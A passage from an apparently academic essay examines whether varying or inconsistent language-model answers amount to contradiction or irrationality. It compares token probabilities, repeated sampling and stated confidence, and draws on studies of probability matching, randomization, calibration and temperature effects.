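Calling the different answers contradictory treats each one as an assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes as "the act of claiming that something is the case". People who assert something commit themselves to it, and others can hold them to it. A clerk who told seven callers that the council would approve the bridge, and three that it would not, would have misled someone. Each user of the model is like one of those callers, because a user who gets a flat "Yes" can't tell from it that three runs in ten produce "No".

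*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that Claude 4.7 gave conflicting answers when asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe. In one run it said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the site's domain. In another it insisted that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality, so a user who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it. The study ran 270 prompts ten times each and rated the models as consistent on between 89.6% and 97.4% of them. It counted a prompt as consistent if its agreement score was above 0.5, so a prompt could pass even if some of its ten answers conflicted.

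Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They argue that base models fail the first requirement, and that models trained for correctness may meet it but still fail the second. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that models own their outputs as commitments. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong considerations on both sides. If models cannot assert, the charge may fall on someone else, since people can use AI systems to make their own assertions, as Butlin and Viebahn note. A council that put the model on its website to answer residents would then be in the clerk's position.

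Even if every answer is an assertion, the ten answers do not show that the model has contradictory beliefs. A person who is 70% confident and says "Yes" without qualification overstates their confidence. If the model is 70% confident, all ten of its answers overstate its confidence, and they would do so even if all ten were "Yes". The model could avoid this by saying "probably". A user who insists on one word is asking for a best guess, so an unqualified answer overstates nothing, but the three "No" answers are still faulty because they are not the model's best guess.

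### The case for two draws from one state

A defender of the model can say that the ten answers all come from one 70/30 distribution and that the model never held two of them at once, just as a coin can land heads and then tails without its bias changing. The model also need not have settled on "Yes" before it wrote the word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model is asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 and reveal it later. If an experimenter repeats the game with the temperature at zero until the final question and above zero for the reply, the revealed number may differ between runs even though everything before it was the same. So a reply of "7" does not show that the model had chosen 7 earlier. The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

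This defense rebuts the charge of contradictory belief, but two users who ask the bridge question separately will still get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and each time one of them will be misinformed. An evaluator can call the model unreliable for that reason without attributing any belief to it.

A model can give identical answers and still be unreliable, though. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested the small model Gemma 2 on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five styles of prompt. Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 of the questions.

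### When both answers fall in one conversation

The defense is weaker within a single conversation, because the model's first answer is part of the input for its second, which is therefore drawn from a new distribution. A model whose answers depend properly on the earlier text should seldom reverse itself without a reason. Suppose a model first says "Yes" with probability 0.7, repeats a "Yes" with probability 0.95, and repeats a "No" with probability 0.90. It will give opposite answers in 6.5% of conversations (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10). A rate near 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) would suggest that the second answer did not depend on the first.

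Some reversals are legitimate. The user may have supplied news about the vote, or the model may withdraw its first answer and explain the mistake. The user may also have asked for variety. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to write two digits in one reply, each "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability of "1" was just under a half, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always wrote "0" first and then usually wrote "1", apparently to bring the overall proportion closer to the target. The two digits don't contradict each other, because neither makes a claim.

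Suppose a model answers "Yes" and later "No" to the same question in the same text, without new information, a retraction of the first answer or a request for variety. The answers can't be defended as two separate draws, because the model had the first in its context when it gave the second. This is the clearest contradiction an evaluator can find in a model's answers, although someone who denies that models have beliefs will still call it a defect in the text rather than in a mind.

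Users can also argue a model out of its answer. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tested models in 20-turn conversations that used a new strategy each turn to undermine a claim, with earlier concessions kept in the context. The paper argues that a model should keep a claim it is really committed to when a user points out that its other statements conflict with the claim, and should reconsider those statements or the inference instead.

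Claims that a model considers equally probable can differ in how easily it gives them up when challenged. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the stability of a belief as the share of other statements, among those the model does not disbelieve, that it could suppose true while still holding the belief. Among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A 70/30 split across ten fresh runs therefore doesn't show whether the model would keep its answer when challenged.

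### The cost of answering at random

As with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, a model that samples its answers will be right less often than one that always gives the likelier answer. To see how much it loses, consider a large set of questions for which the evidence makes one answer 70% likely to be right, and a model whose credences match the evidence. If it gives the likelier answer with probability *q*, its chance of being right is

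$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q.$$

| Way of answering | Probability of giving the likelier answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to belief | 0.70 | 58.0% |
| The commoner answer among three samples | 0.784 | 61.4% |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | 0.845 | 63.8% |
| Always the likelier answer | 1 | 70.0% |

The model in the top row has correct credences and a coherent distribution, but it still loses 12 percentage points because of how it turns credences into answers. For any probability *p* of at least 0.5, the loss is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*). The loss is zero at 0.5, where both answers are equally good, and at 1, where the model never picks the wrong answer. It is largest at 0.75, where it reaches 12.5 points.

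The loss can be much greater if the answers vary more than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence makes "Yes" 95% likely, but the model answers "Yes" in only 70% of runs. It will be right 68% of the time, whereas always answering "Yes" would make it right 95% of the time.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, does not always produce the more probable answer. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.40, "No" with 0.35, and "Not", as in "Not by June", with 0.25. Greedy decoding produces "Yes", although the two negative openings have a combined probability of 0.60. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats decoding as a decision problem and points out that choosing the most probable output is best only if every other output counts as equally wrong. That standard is reasonable for a yes-or-no answer but poor for a paragraph,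 which could be worded in many equally good ways.

People often answer in proportion to probability too. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, discuss experiments on this habit, called probability matching, in which participants choose between levers that pay out at different rates. If one lever pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, a person who matches pulls the better lever about 70% of the time, when pulling it every time would earn more. Vul and colleagues measure how far people depart from matching by a number *L*:

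$$\left(\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}\right)^{L} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s}$$

*p*ₑ is the probability that the better lever pays, and *p*ₛ is how often people choose it. Exact matching gives an *L* of 1, and higher values mean that people favor the better lever more strongly. This is the temperature formula with *L* in place of 1/τ. Someone who pulls the 70% lever 84.5% of the time has an *L* of 2 and chooses like a model at temperature 0.5. In a reanalysis of 25 matching studies, Vul and colleagues found that people came closer to always choosing the better option when more money depended on it.

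In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told Gemma 4 to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the two probabilities differed, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 answers it gave without reasoning. Foster contrasts this with human matching, but the tasks differ because Gemma 4 failed to follow an instruction to mix, while the people at the levers were free to maximize and would have earned more by doing so.

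### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues defend acting on very few samples by counting the time sampling takes. Suppose a person has 100 seconds to make decisions, each action takes one second, and each correct choice earns a dollar. Guessing at random earns about $50. If considering one possible outcome before each action takes another second, the person can make at most 50 decisions and cannot beat guessing even by getting them all right.

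Taking several samples before each decision can earn more when samples are quick. In the 70% problem, if a sample takes a tenth of a second, acting on one sample allows 91 decisions and earns about $52.70. Taking three samples raises accuracy to 61.4% but allows only 77 decisions, which earn about $47.20. If a sample takes a hundredth of a second, taking seven before each decision earns the most. Vul and colleagues average over problems of varying difficulty and find that one sample is best whenever it takes more than a tenth as long as the action, provided a mistake costs as much as a correct choice earns.

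This argument cannot justify random one-word answers from a model that does not reason first. The network has already computed the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before the software draws a token, and picking the larger one is as quick as drawing at random. The person in the argument has to spend time drawing samples because they don't know the probabilities.

The defense fits a reasoning model better, because it takes many runs to find out which answer the model is more likely to reach. A user who wants a restaurant recommendation can reasonably accept the result of one run. For a diagnosis, the effort of a few more runs is small compared with the harm of a mistake, and the human studies suggest that people make a similar adjustment when the stakes rise.

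### Randomness in place of memory

Decision theorists have a general argument against randomizing. The expected value of a random choice is an average of the values of its options, so it cannot exceed the value of the best option. In the equation above, the chance of being right rises linearly with *q*, so some fixed answer is always at least as good as any mixture. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, accepts this argument but identifies two kinds of situation where it does not apply. An agent may have no chance to think further when the best option it has found involves randomizing, or it may have too little memory to carry out a better plan.

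The best way for a driver to handle 35 stop signs can depend on whether they have memory. Each time the driver doesn't stop, they have a 10% chance of getting a ticket, which costs 20 units. Stopping *K* times costs a total of 1.1 to the power *K*, because each stop wears the car more than the last. Always stopping costs 28.1, and never stopping costs 70 on average. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an average cost of 27.1, but the driver has to remember how many signs they have skipped. A driver with no memory can instead skip each sign with probability 0.1. This costs 27.4 on average, less than always stopping or never stopping, which are the only fixed policies available without memory.

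Another of Icard's examples concerns belief. An agent watches tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time and must keep guessing which, but it can remember only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. Since tails eventually turns up in either case, this rule is right only 57% of the time after 200 tosses and is barely better than chance after 500. If the agent instead goes back to guessing 99% with probability 0.03 whenever it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time after the first few dozen tosses.

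Pigeons seem to randomize when a fixed pattern is too long for them to remember. In experiments that Icard describes, birds earned food by producing every short sequence of left and right pecks equally often. When the sequences were two pecks long, the birds learned a fixed pattern. For sequences of three, the shortest pattern that works is eight pecks long, and no bird found it. Instead, almost all came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

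A model that starts each conversation afresh is like the forgetful driver. If thousands of visitors ask it where to park and it always names the same lot, the lot will fill up. Varying the answer spreads people out, even though no conversation has a record of the others. This argument applies to tasks where the value of an answer depends on the other answers, but not to the bridge question, because a "No" in one conversation doesn't make a "Yes" in another more likely to be true.

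### Unpredictability in games

Randomizing also helps against an opponent. If a soccer player usually kicks penalties to the left, the goalkeeper can more easily guess which way to dive. A simple version of this contest has only one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In that equilibrium, each player chooses left or right with equal probability. Strategies that randomize like this are called mixed strategies.

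The argument against randomizing has some force even here. If the kicker thinks the goalkeeper is slightly more likely to dive right, kicking left is better than tossing a coin. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) concludes that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences. Icard answers that a kicker with no time to outguess a shrewd opponent can reasonably settle for the even chance that a coin toss guarantees.

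Sampling from a model does not by itself produce the right mixture of answers. Foster tested six models on matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In one version, the matching player's prize for matching on a particular action was eight times the base prize. That player should still choose each action half the time, because the mixture is meant to give the opponent nothing to exploit. With reasoning on, the models chose the action with the large prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much as people had in an earlier experiment. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but that it had to pick one action, and it chose the one with the large prize.

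When Foster also gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, an opponent had no detectable advantage against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. The other four models did not always use the tool or used it imperfectly, and an opponent who knew their patterns could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that makes a model's moves in rock-paper-scissors random enough to withstand a strong opponent. The game-theoretic defense could therefore apply to a model that chooses which tax returns to audit, if something ensures that it mixes its choices in the right proportions. The defense does not apply to a question about a bridge, because the person asking is not trying to outguess the model and gains nothing from its unpredictability.

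### Choosing to randomize

Some economists think that people vary their choices on purpose. In 1985 Mark Machina proposed that a person may prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone. Such a person, asked repeatedly to choose between two lotteries, would pick each some of the time to get the mixture. People might do this to hedge their risks or to avoid regretting a firm choice.

The evidence for this is mixed. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times. When the repeats were far apart, 84% of participants varied at least one choice. When the repeats came in a row and participants knew it, 65% still did, which is hard to explain by forgetfulness. In the consecutive repeats, participants' mouse movements were less direct on the first choice than on later ones, as if they had made a plan at the start. But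 when the repeats were far apart, 24% of participants also varied their choices between lotteries even though one was plainly better. Hedging cannot explain that, since any mixture would be worse than the better lottery.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, attribute most inconsistency in people's choices to noise, which has more effect when two options are nearly equal in value. They let people set the probability of getting each option, and these probabilities did not match how often the same people picked each option in repeated choices. When a coin toss cost money, participants took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. Some people like to randomize, but that preference does not explain most of the variation in their choices.

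Keshet denies that random variation between a language model's fresh runs is choice. A model that can see its past answers sometimes behaves more like a person with a plan. When Foster told Gemma 4 to choose two letters equally often and showed it its earlier choices, it picked each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences of ten. A model that requests a random number and acts on it comes closer still to deliberate randomization. With a random-number tool, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the models' actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

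A developer might leave the bridge answers random to hedge against every resident being wrong at once. Suppose the council really has a 70% chance of approving the bridge and a thousand residents ask the model about it. If the model always says "Yes", all of them will be right or all of them will be wrong. If it samples, saying "Yes" 70% of the time, about 700 will be right if the council approves the bridge and 300 if it does not. Sampling lowers the average number of correct answers from 700 to 580, but it removes the 30% chance that everyone is wrong together. A developer who feared that outcome above all might accept the lower average, though no individual resident would get a better answer. If the model wrote "70%" instead, it would tell all of them how uncertain the outcome is without giving any of them the less likely answer.

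## Comparing token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

To find the probability a model assigns to the bridge being approved, an examiner can read its token probabilities, count its answers over many runs, or ask it for a percentage. Each method involves practical choices, some of which change the result as much as switching methods would.

### Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to read when every answer is a single token. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes a method that labels the options A, B, C and D, ends the prompt with "Final answer:", and applies the softmax to the scores of those four labels alone. A model may favor one letter regardless of what it stands for, so the coin-flip tests in *BayesBench* (2026) use A for heads in some runs and for tails in others.

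Comparing only the probabilities of valid labels hides how likely the model was to answer with a valid label at all. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared the raw probability of a model's chosen label with its share of the probability of all valid labels. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For the small model Mistral-7B, with one prompt on a sentiment classification test, the error was 0.891 using raw probabilities and 0.066 using shares. Researchers commonly report both quantities under the same name.

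The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Some researchers therefore use the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens. This can be useful for ranking answers, but it is not the probability of the answer. If two rival four-token answers have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, their geometric means are 0.84 and 0.80. An examiner who treated these means as credences would find that they sum to 1.64, but this incoherence would come only from the formula.

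It also matters whether the model reasons before answering. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored multiple-choice answers by the first character of the reply. When the prompt asked for reasoning, replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the average measured accuracy of five models on a science test fell from 80% to 14%. When the researchers added "Final answer:" to the end of the same replies and had the models choose a letter, accuracy was 81%. A token probability read from the start of those replies would have been just as misleading.

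Reading the probability after the reasoning avoids this problem, but the probability then depends on the reasoning in that run, as Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds*. For a reasoning model, the simplest method is therefore to count final answers over many runs.

Even on one question, token probabilities can measure either how likely the model is to produce an answer or how likely it is to output "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) computed both for the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, with ten candidate answers to each. The same answer scored highest on both measures for only 592 questions. For the second measure, they divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which is also how Hofweber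 and colleagues approximate credence in practice.

### Counting answers and asking for a number

An examiner who counts answers has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, had GPT-4o identify answers with the same meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Suppose a hundred runs produce "mitochondria" 40 times, "the mitochondrion" 35 times and "chloroplasts" 25 times. The confidence is 40% if the examiner compares strings and 75% if they compare meanings.

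Refusals and malformed replies create a similar problem. If 100 runs produce 60 "Yes" answers, 20 "No" answers and 20 refusals, the share of "Yes" is 60% with the refusals included and 75% without them. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) leaves invalid replies out when testing a model but reports how many there were, so readers can see how much the omission might matter.

The simplest way to get a stated credence is to ask for the model's best guess and the probability that it is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* instead uses a separate prompt with a choice of ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. Bands this wide can hide a small incoherence, such as two credences that sum to 1.05. Phrases may also change meaning when the examiner does not attach numbers to them. *How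 Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they believed.

With access to token probabilities, an examiner can learn more from one run than the single number the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supplies the characters "0." and reads the probability *P*(*d*) of each digit *d* that could follow. The confidence is

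$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right),$$

where the added 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its band. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.79. Because the examiner has already written "0.", the model can't express complete certainty, and the highest possible result is 0.95.

Sometimes a model does not write a usable number. With one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five prompts, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on the sentiment test, though with most of the other prompts it usually gave one. Averaging over prompts would hide this failure, and an examiner who silently dropped the unreadable replies would judge the model on an unrepresentative sample.

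A model's stated confidence may also be uninformative, even when the number is readable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

When a model is asked about rival answers separately, its stated credences can sum to more than 100%. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that a model with little information about a subject gives a claim a higher probability because it appears in the prompt. They correct for this by dividing each credence by the total, which here gives 50% for each year.

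They add that the original numbers may not be strictly irrational, because each answer rests on different information: that someone suggested that year. An examiner could test this by naming both years in both prompts and changing only which one the model has to rate. If the credences still summed to 1.2, a difference in information could not justify them.

### Several readouts of the same answers

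Between 2022 and 2024, researchers reached conflicting conclusions about which measure of confidence is best. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among repeated answers better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reviews these studies' methods and shows that they compared different things. Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities, so they counted answers in ten samples. Ni and colleagues measured token probabilities using a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain.

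*Same Answer, Different Confidence* also tests how much such choices matter. It pairs five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model gives an answer and a stated confidence. The researchers then keep both fixed and change only the text that precedes the answer when they measure its token probability. They calculate this probability as the geometric mean over the answer's tokens.

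| Text before the answer | Average token score | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| An instruction to give a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one with probability 0.702. That was better than the token score read after the plain question but worse than the token score read after the full instruction, although the answers were identical. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better readout changed by more than noise could explain, for both ranking and calibration.

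Most of the change came from the instruction. One likely reason is that a model given a plain question may start with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a bare name. When the models chose among lettered options instead, which readout did better on the ranking measure never changed. Offering options can therefore avoid much of the problem, but it also changes the question.

Stated confidence depended partly on how an answer was written. When the researchers gave the models trivia answers to rate, confidence in a correct answer averaged 11 percentage points higher for the standard form than for an accepted alternative. This is closer to incoherence than a gap between two readouts is, because both answers name the same thing. But a model might rate a variant spelling lower because it might not be accepted as correct, so an examiner would have to ask about the fact itself to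 be sure the model was incoherent.

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token probability in five small models, using 500 questions from each of five tests. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models answered between 16% and 29% of questions correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions. Token probabilities were better calibrated in all five models. On the four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better.

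The confidence these models stated was much too high, but overconfident probabilities can still be coherent. The gap between stated confidence and token probability does not prove incoherence either, because the two can measure different things, as Wagner and Abend argue.

Kim and colleagues examined how each readout responds to evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions in science, trivia and arithmetic, sometimes with a passage that helped and sometimes with one that did not. The prompts allowed no reasoning before the answer. GPT-4o's results on arithmetic problems show how far apart the readouts can be:

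| Readout of GPT-4o | No passage | Passage with correct reasoning | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Token probability | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o got between 24% and 30% of the problems right without a passage, depending on the readout, and 97% when given a passage with the correct reasoning. All three readouts rose, as they should, but stated confidence had little room to rise because it started high.

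Kim and colleagues then varied the strength of the evidence. Both versions of a passage contained the correct answer, but one might cite a reputable source and the other an anonymous post. Stronger evidence raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement among repeated answers (p = 0.038), but did not detectably raise token probability (p = 0.758). Someone who looked only at token probabilities might conclude that the models ignore the quality of evidence. However, the tests compared averages for whole sets of questions, so they had few data points and could easily have missed a small effect.

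The ranking reverses under a different norm, that irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged. Token probability fell in all six combinations of model and subject when such evidence was added (p = 0.012). Stated confidence fell in five and rose in one (p = 0.059). The share of the most common answer also fell in five and rose in one, and the overall change was not significant (p = 0.366). But on trivia questions that share fell by about ten points for GPT-3.5 and rose by about ten for GPT-4o, so averaging over the models made the repeated answers look more rational than they were.

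The experiment has another weakness as a test of belief. Bayesian norms concern confidence in the same claim before and after the evidence, but Kim and colleagues averaged the models' confidence in whatever answers they gave. In one of their illustrations, a model reads a passage about a flat tire and then answers a biology question with "tire". Its confidence of 0.1 applies to that answer and doesn't show how confident it is in "mitochondria".

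In all of these comparisons, the models answered without reasoning, except under one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompts. The gaps could be larger or smaller in current reasoning models, whose token probabilities outsiders often cannot see.

### Models that describe a coin correctly but flip it badly

In experiments on coin flips, the right probability is known because the prompt states it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so its choice did depend on the stated probabilities.

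Error here is the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference between the actual and intended probability of either one. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it sampled outcomes and 0.03 when it described the distribution. When simply asked to flip a coin, it said "heads" 85% of the time.

Describing these distributions required little more than repeating the prompt. Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where GPT-4o had to know or guess how people had answered. Its average error was 0.22 when it described the distribution of responses and 0.46 when it answered as 100 imaginary people. In repeated calls, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of person and question that they tested.

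Other models show the same gap. Xiao and colleagues gave the open model Llama-3.1-70B sets of 100 computer-generated flips and asked whether each set came from a coin with a particular bias. Llama was good at rejecting the wrong coins. They then had Llama and three other models produce 100 flips for each of 101 coins, whose probabilities of a 1 ranged from 0 to 1. When the prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1, Llama's frequencies were wrong by 25 percentage points on average. The error fell to 12 points when the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat always gave valid answers to prompts such as rolling a die, but their token probabilities differed from the theoretical ones.

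Xiao and colleagues reduced the error by having a computer flip a fair coin and asking the model whether to accept each result. To imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model should accept every head and three in seven tails. Accepted heads are then 50% of all flips and accepted tails 21.4%, so 70% of the accepted flips are heads. This method cut Llama's average error across all wordings from 20 points to 6. The model had to make random choices in both tasks, so its accuracy as a sampler depended on how the researchers framed the choice.

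The error usually arises before the software draws a token. Arabi and colleagues told the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B that a coin had a 0.005 probability of heads, and it gave "heads" a token probability of 0.678. No temperature can fix this, because temperature changes the gap between the tokens' probabilities but not which token is more likely. Across the new types of distribution they tested, choosing the best temperature for each removed only 19% of the error. Training the model to match stated distributions removed 36%, and it lowered the token probability of "heads" for that coin to 0.041.

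Training also seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues found that the average error rose from about 0.20 in each of three base models to between 0.34 and 0.54 in their instruction-tuned versions. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the models from every stage, the error grew with each stage of further training. Wagner and Abend's argument that rewards concentrate probability on the best answer explains part of this pattern. But rewards cannot be the only cause, because the error in OLMo-2 had already grown after the first stage, which used example answers and no rewards.

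If a model is told to randomize, writes "70%" for A and then picks A every time, it has failed to follow the instruction, as people often do, but it has not contradicted itself. An examiner who treated the frequency of A as the model's credence would wrongly conclude that the model was certain of A. A model that fails to sample from a distribution may also fail to state its probabilities correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B usually named the correct type of distribution and its parameters, but the individual probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its samples.

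### How temperature alone can create a Dutch book

Temperature can change whether a model is judged rational, even if its token probabilities at temperature 1 are coherent. Suppose the council will approve the bridge, reject it or postpone the vote, and a model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. It gives the same probabilities whether the examiner offers all three outcomes at once or asks a separate yes-or-no question about each, with the remaining probability going to "No".

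At temperature 0.5 every probability is squared and then rescaled so that the answers to each question sum to 1. In the three-way question, approval gets

$$\frac{0.50^2}{0.50^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.67.$$

In the yes-or-no question it gets

$$\frac{0.50^2}{0.50^2 + 0.50^2} = 0.50.$$

The model now seems to change its mind about approval depending on how the examiner asks. The yes-or-no probabilities also stop adding up:

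| Temperature | Approval, three-way question | Approval, yes/no | Rejection, yes/no | Postponement, yes/no | Sum of the yes/no probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.23 |

Changing only the temperature can expose the same network, with the same scores, to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets it is certain to lose money on. If its yes-or-no probabilities at temperature 0.5 are used as prices, a bookmaker can spend 70 cents in total on three tickets, one for each outcome, that each pay a dollar if that outcome occurs, and is certain to collect a dollar. At temperature 2, the bookmaker can sell the three tickets for $1.23 and pay out only a dollar. At temperature 1, there is no Dutch book.

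An examiner would not find the problem by comparing each claim with its negation. At temperature 0.5, the model answers "Yes" to rejection with probability 0.10 and would answer "Yes" to no rejection with probability 0.90. The two probabilities sum to 1 at every temperature if they do at temperature 1. The incoherence appears only when the examiner combines three or more outcomes or compares questions with different numbers of options.

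An examiner who knows the temperature can undo its effect on one-token answers by raising the odds to the power of the temperature. At temperature 0.5, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, which restores the probability of 0.25. This correction does not work for a model that reasons before answering, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. Examiners also cannot use it on a closed model whose developer does not disclose the temperature.

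### Which readout a charge of irrationality should fall on

Researchers should judge irrationality by the measure that people or software rely on, whether that is token probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* similarly recommends that if a model uses a token score to decide whether to give an answer, researchers should read the score under the prompt that produced that answer.

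For an assistant that gives forecasts, it is usually best to test the stated credences, because users read them as probabilities and each refers to a named event. Temperature can change which number the model writes, but it does not systematically turn 25% into 10%. If the model in the temperature example writes 50%, 25% and 25%, its forecasts are coherent, even if it says "Yes" to the three outcomes in 50%, 10% and 10% of runs. Forecasts of 50%, 40% and 30% would be incoherent even if the model's token probabilities were coherent. To call the model itself irrational, an examiner would also have to argue that the stated numbers express its beliefs, and should check whether its decisions are consistent with them.

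Token probabilities are the right thing to test when software acts on them. Suppose a bank blocks a payment whenever a model gives "Yes, this is fraud" a probability above 0.9. If that probability were incoherent with the model's probability for "No, this is legitimate", it would matter to customers, even if the model stated sensible percentages when asked. The examiner should test these token probabilities with the bank's own prompt and settings.

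Repeated answers are the right thing to judge when someone uses a model to imitate a population, as in the survey experiments. If the simulated voters all give the same answer, any criticism should be of the model's accuracy, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one answer is still coherent.

A small model may state incoherent probabilities out of habit rather than because it has conflicting beliefs. For example, a model that writes "95%" for every claim will give 95% to both approval and rejection, even though at most one of them can happen. The habit explains these numbers without any beliefs about the bridge, so the examiner can call them unusable without calling the model irrational.

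## Testing stated probabilities and separating noise from lasting inconsistency

Suppose a model answers 64% when asked how likely the council is to approve the bridge, and 41% when asked how likely it is not to. These add up to 105%. The extra 5 percentage points may be random variation, which would disappear if an examiner asked each question many times and averaged the answers. If the excess remains, the model seems to hold conflicting beliefs. But psychologists have described how someone with coherent beliefs could give answers that stay incoherent however many are averaged.

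### How a coherent mind gives incoherent averages

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, set out to explain why people's probability judgements break the rules of probability in regular ways. In their example, a visitor to an English village fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick with one throw. The visitor remembers or imagines some throws and counts the successes. If only one throw comes to mind and it succeeds, the raw frequency is 100%, which is far too confident. In the model, the visitor hedges by adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. With *S* successes in *N* samples, the estimate is

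$$\hat{P} = \frac{S + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, gives exactly this estimate for a suitable prior, meaning an opinion held before seeing any samples. A prior weight β of 1 treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the visitor who remembers one success estimates two thirds.

On average, *S* is *N* times the underlying probability *P*(*A*), so the average estimate is

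$$E[\hat{P}(A)] = \frac{N\,P(A) + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

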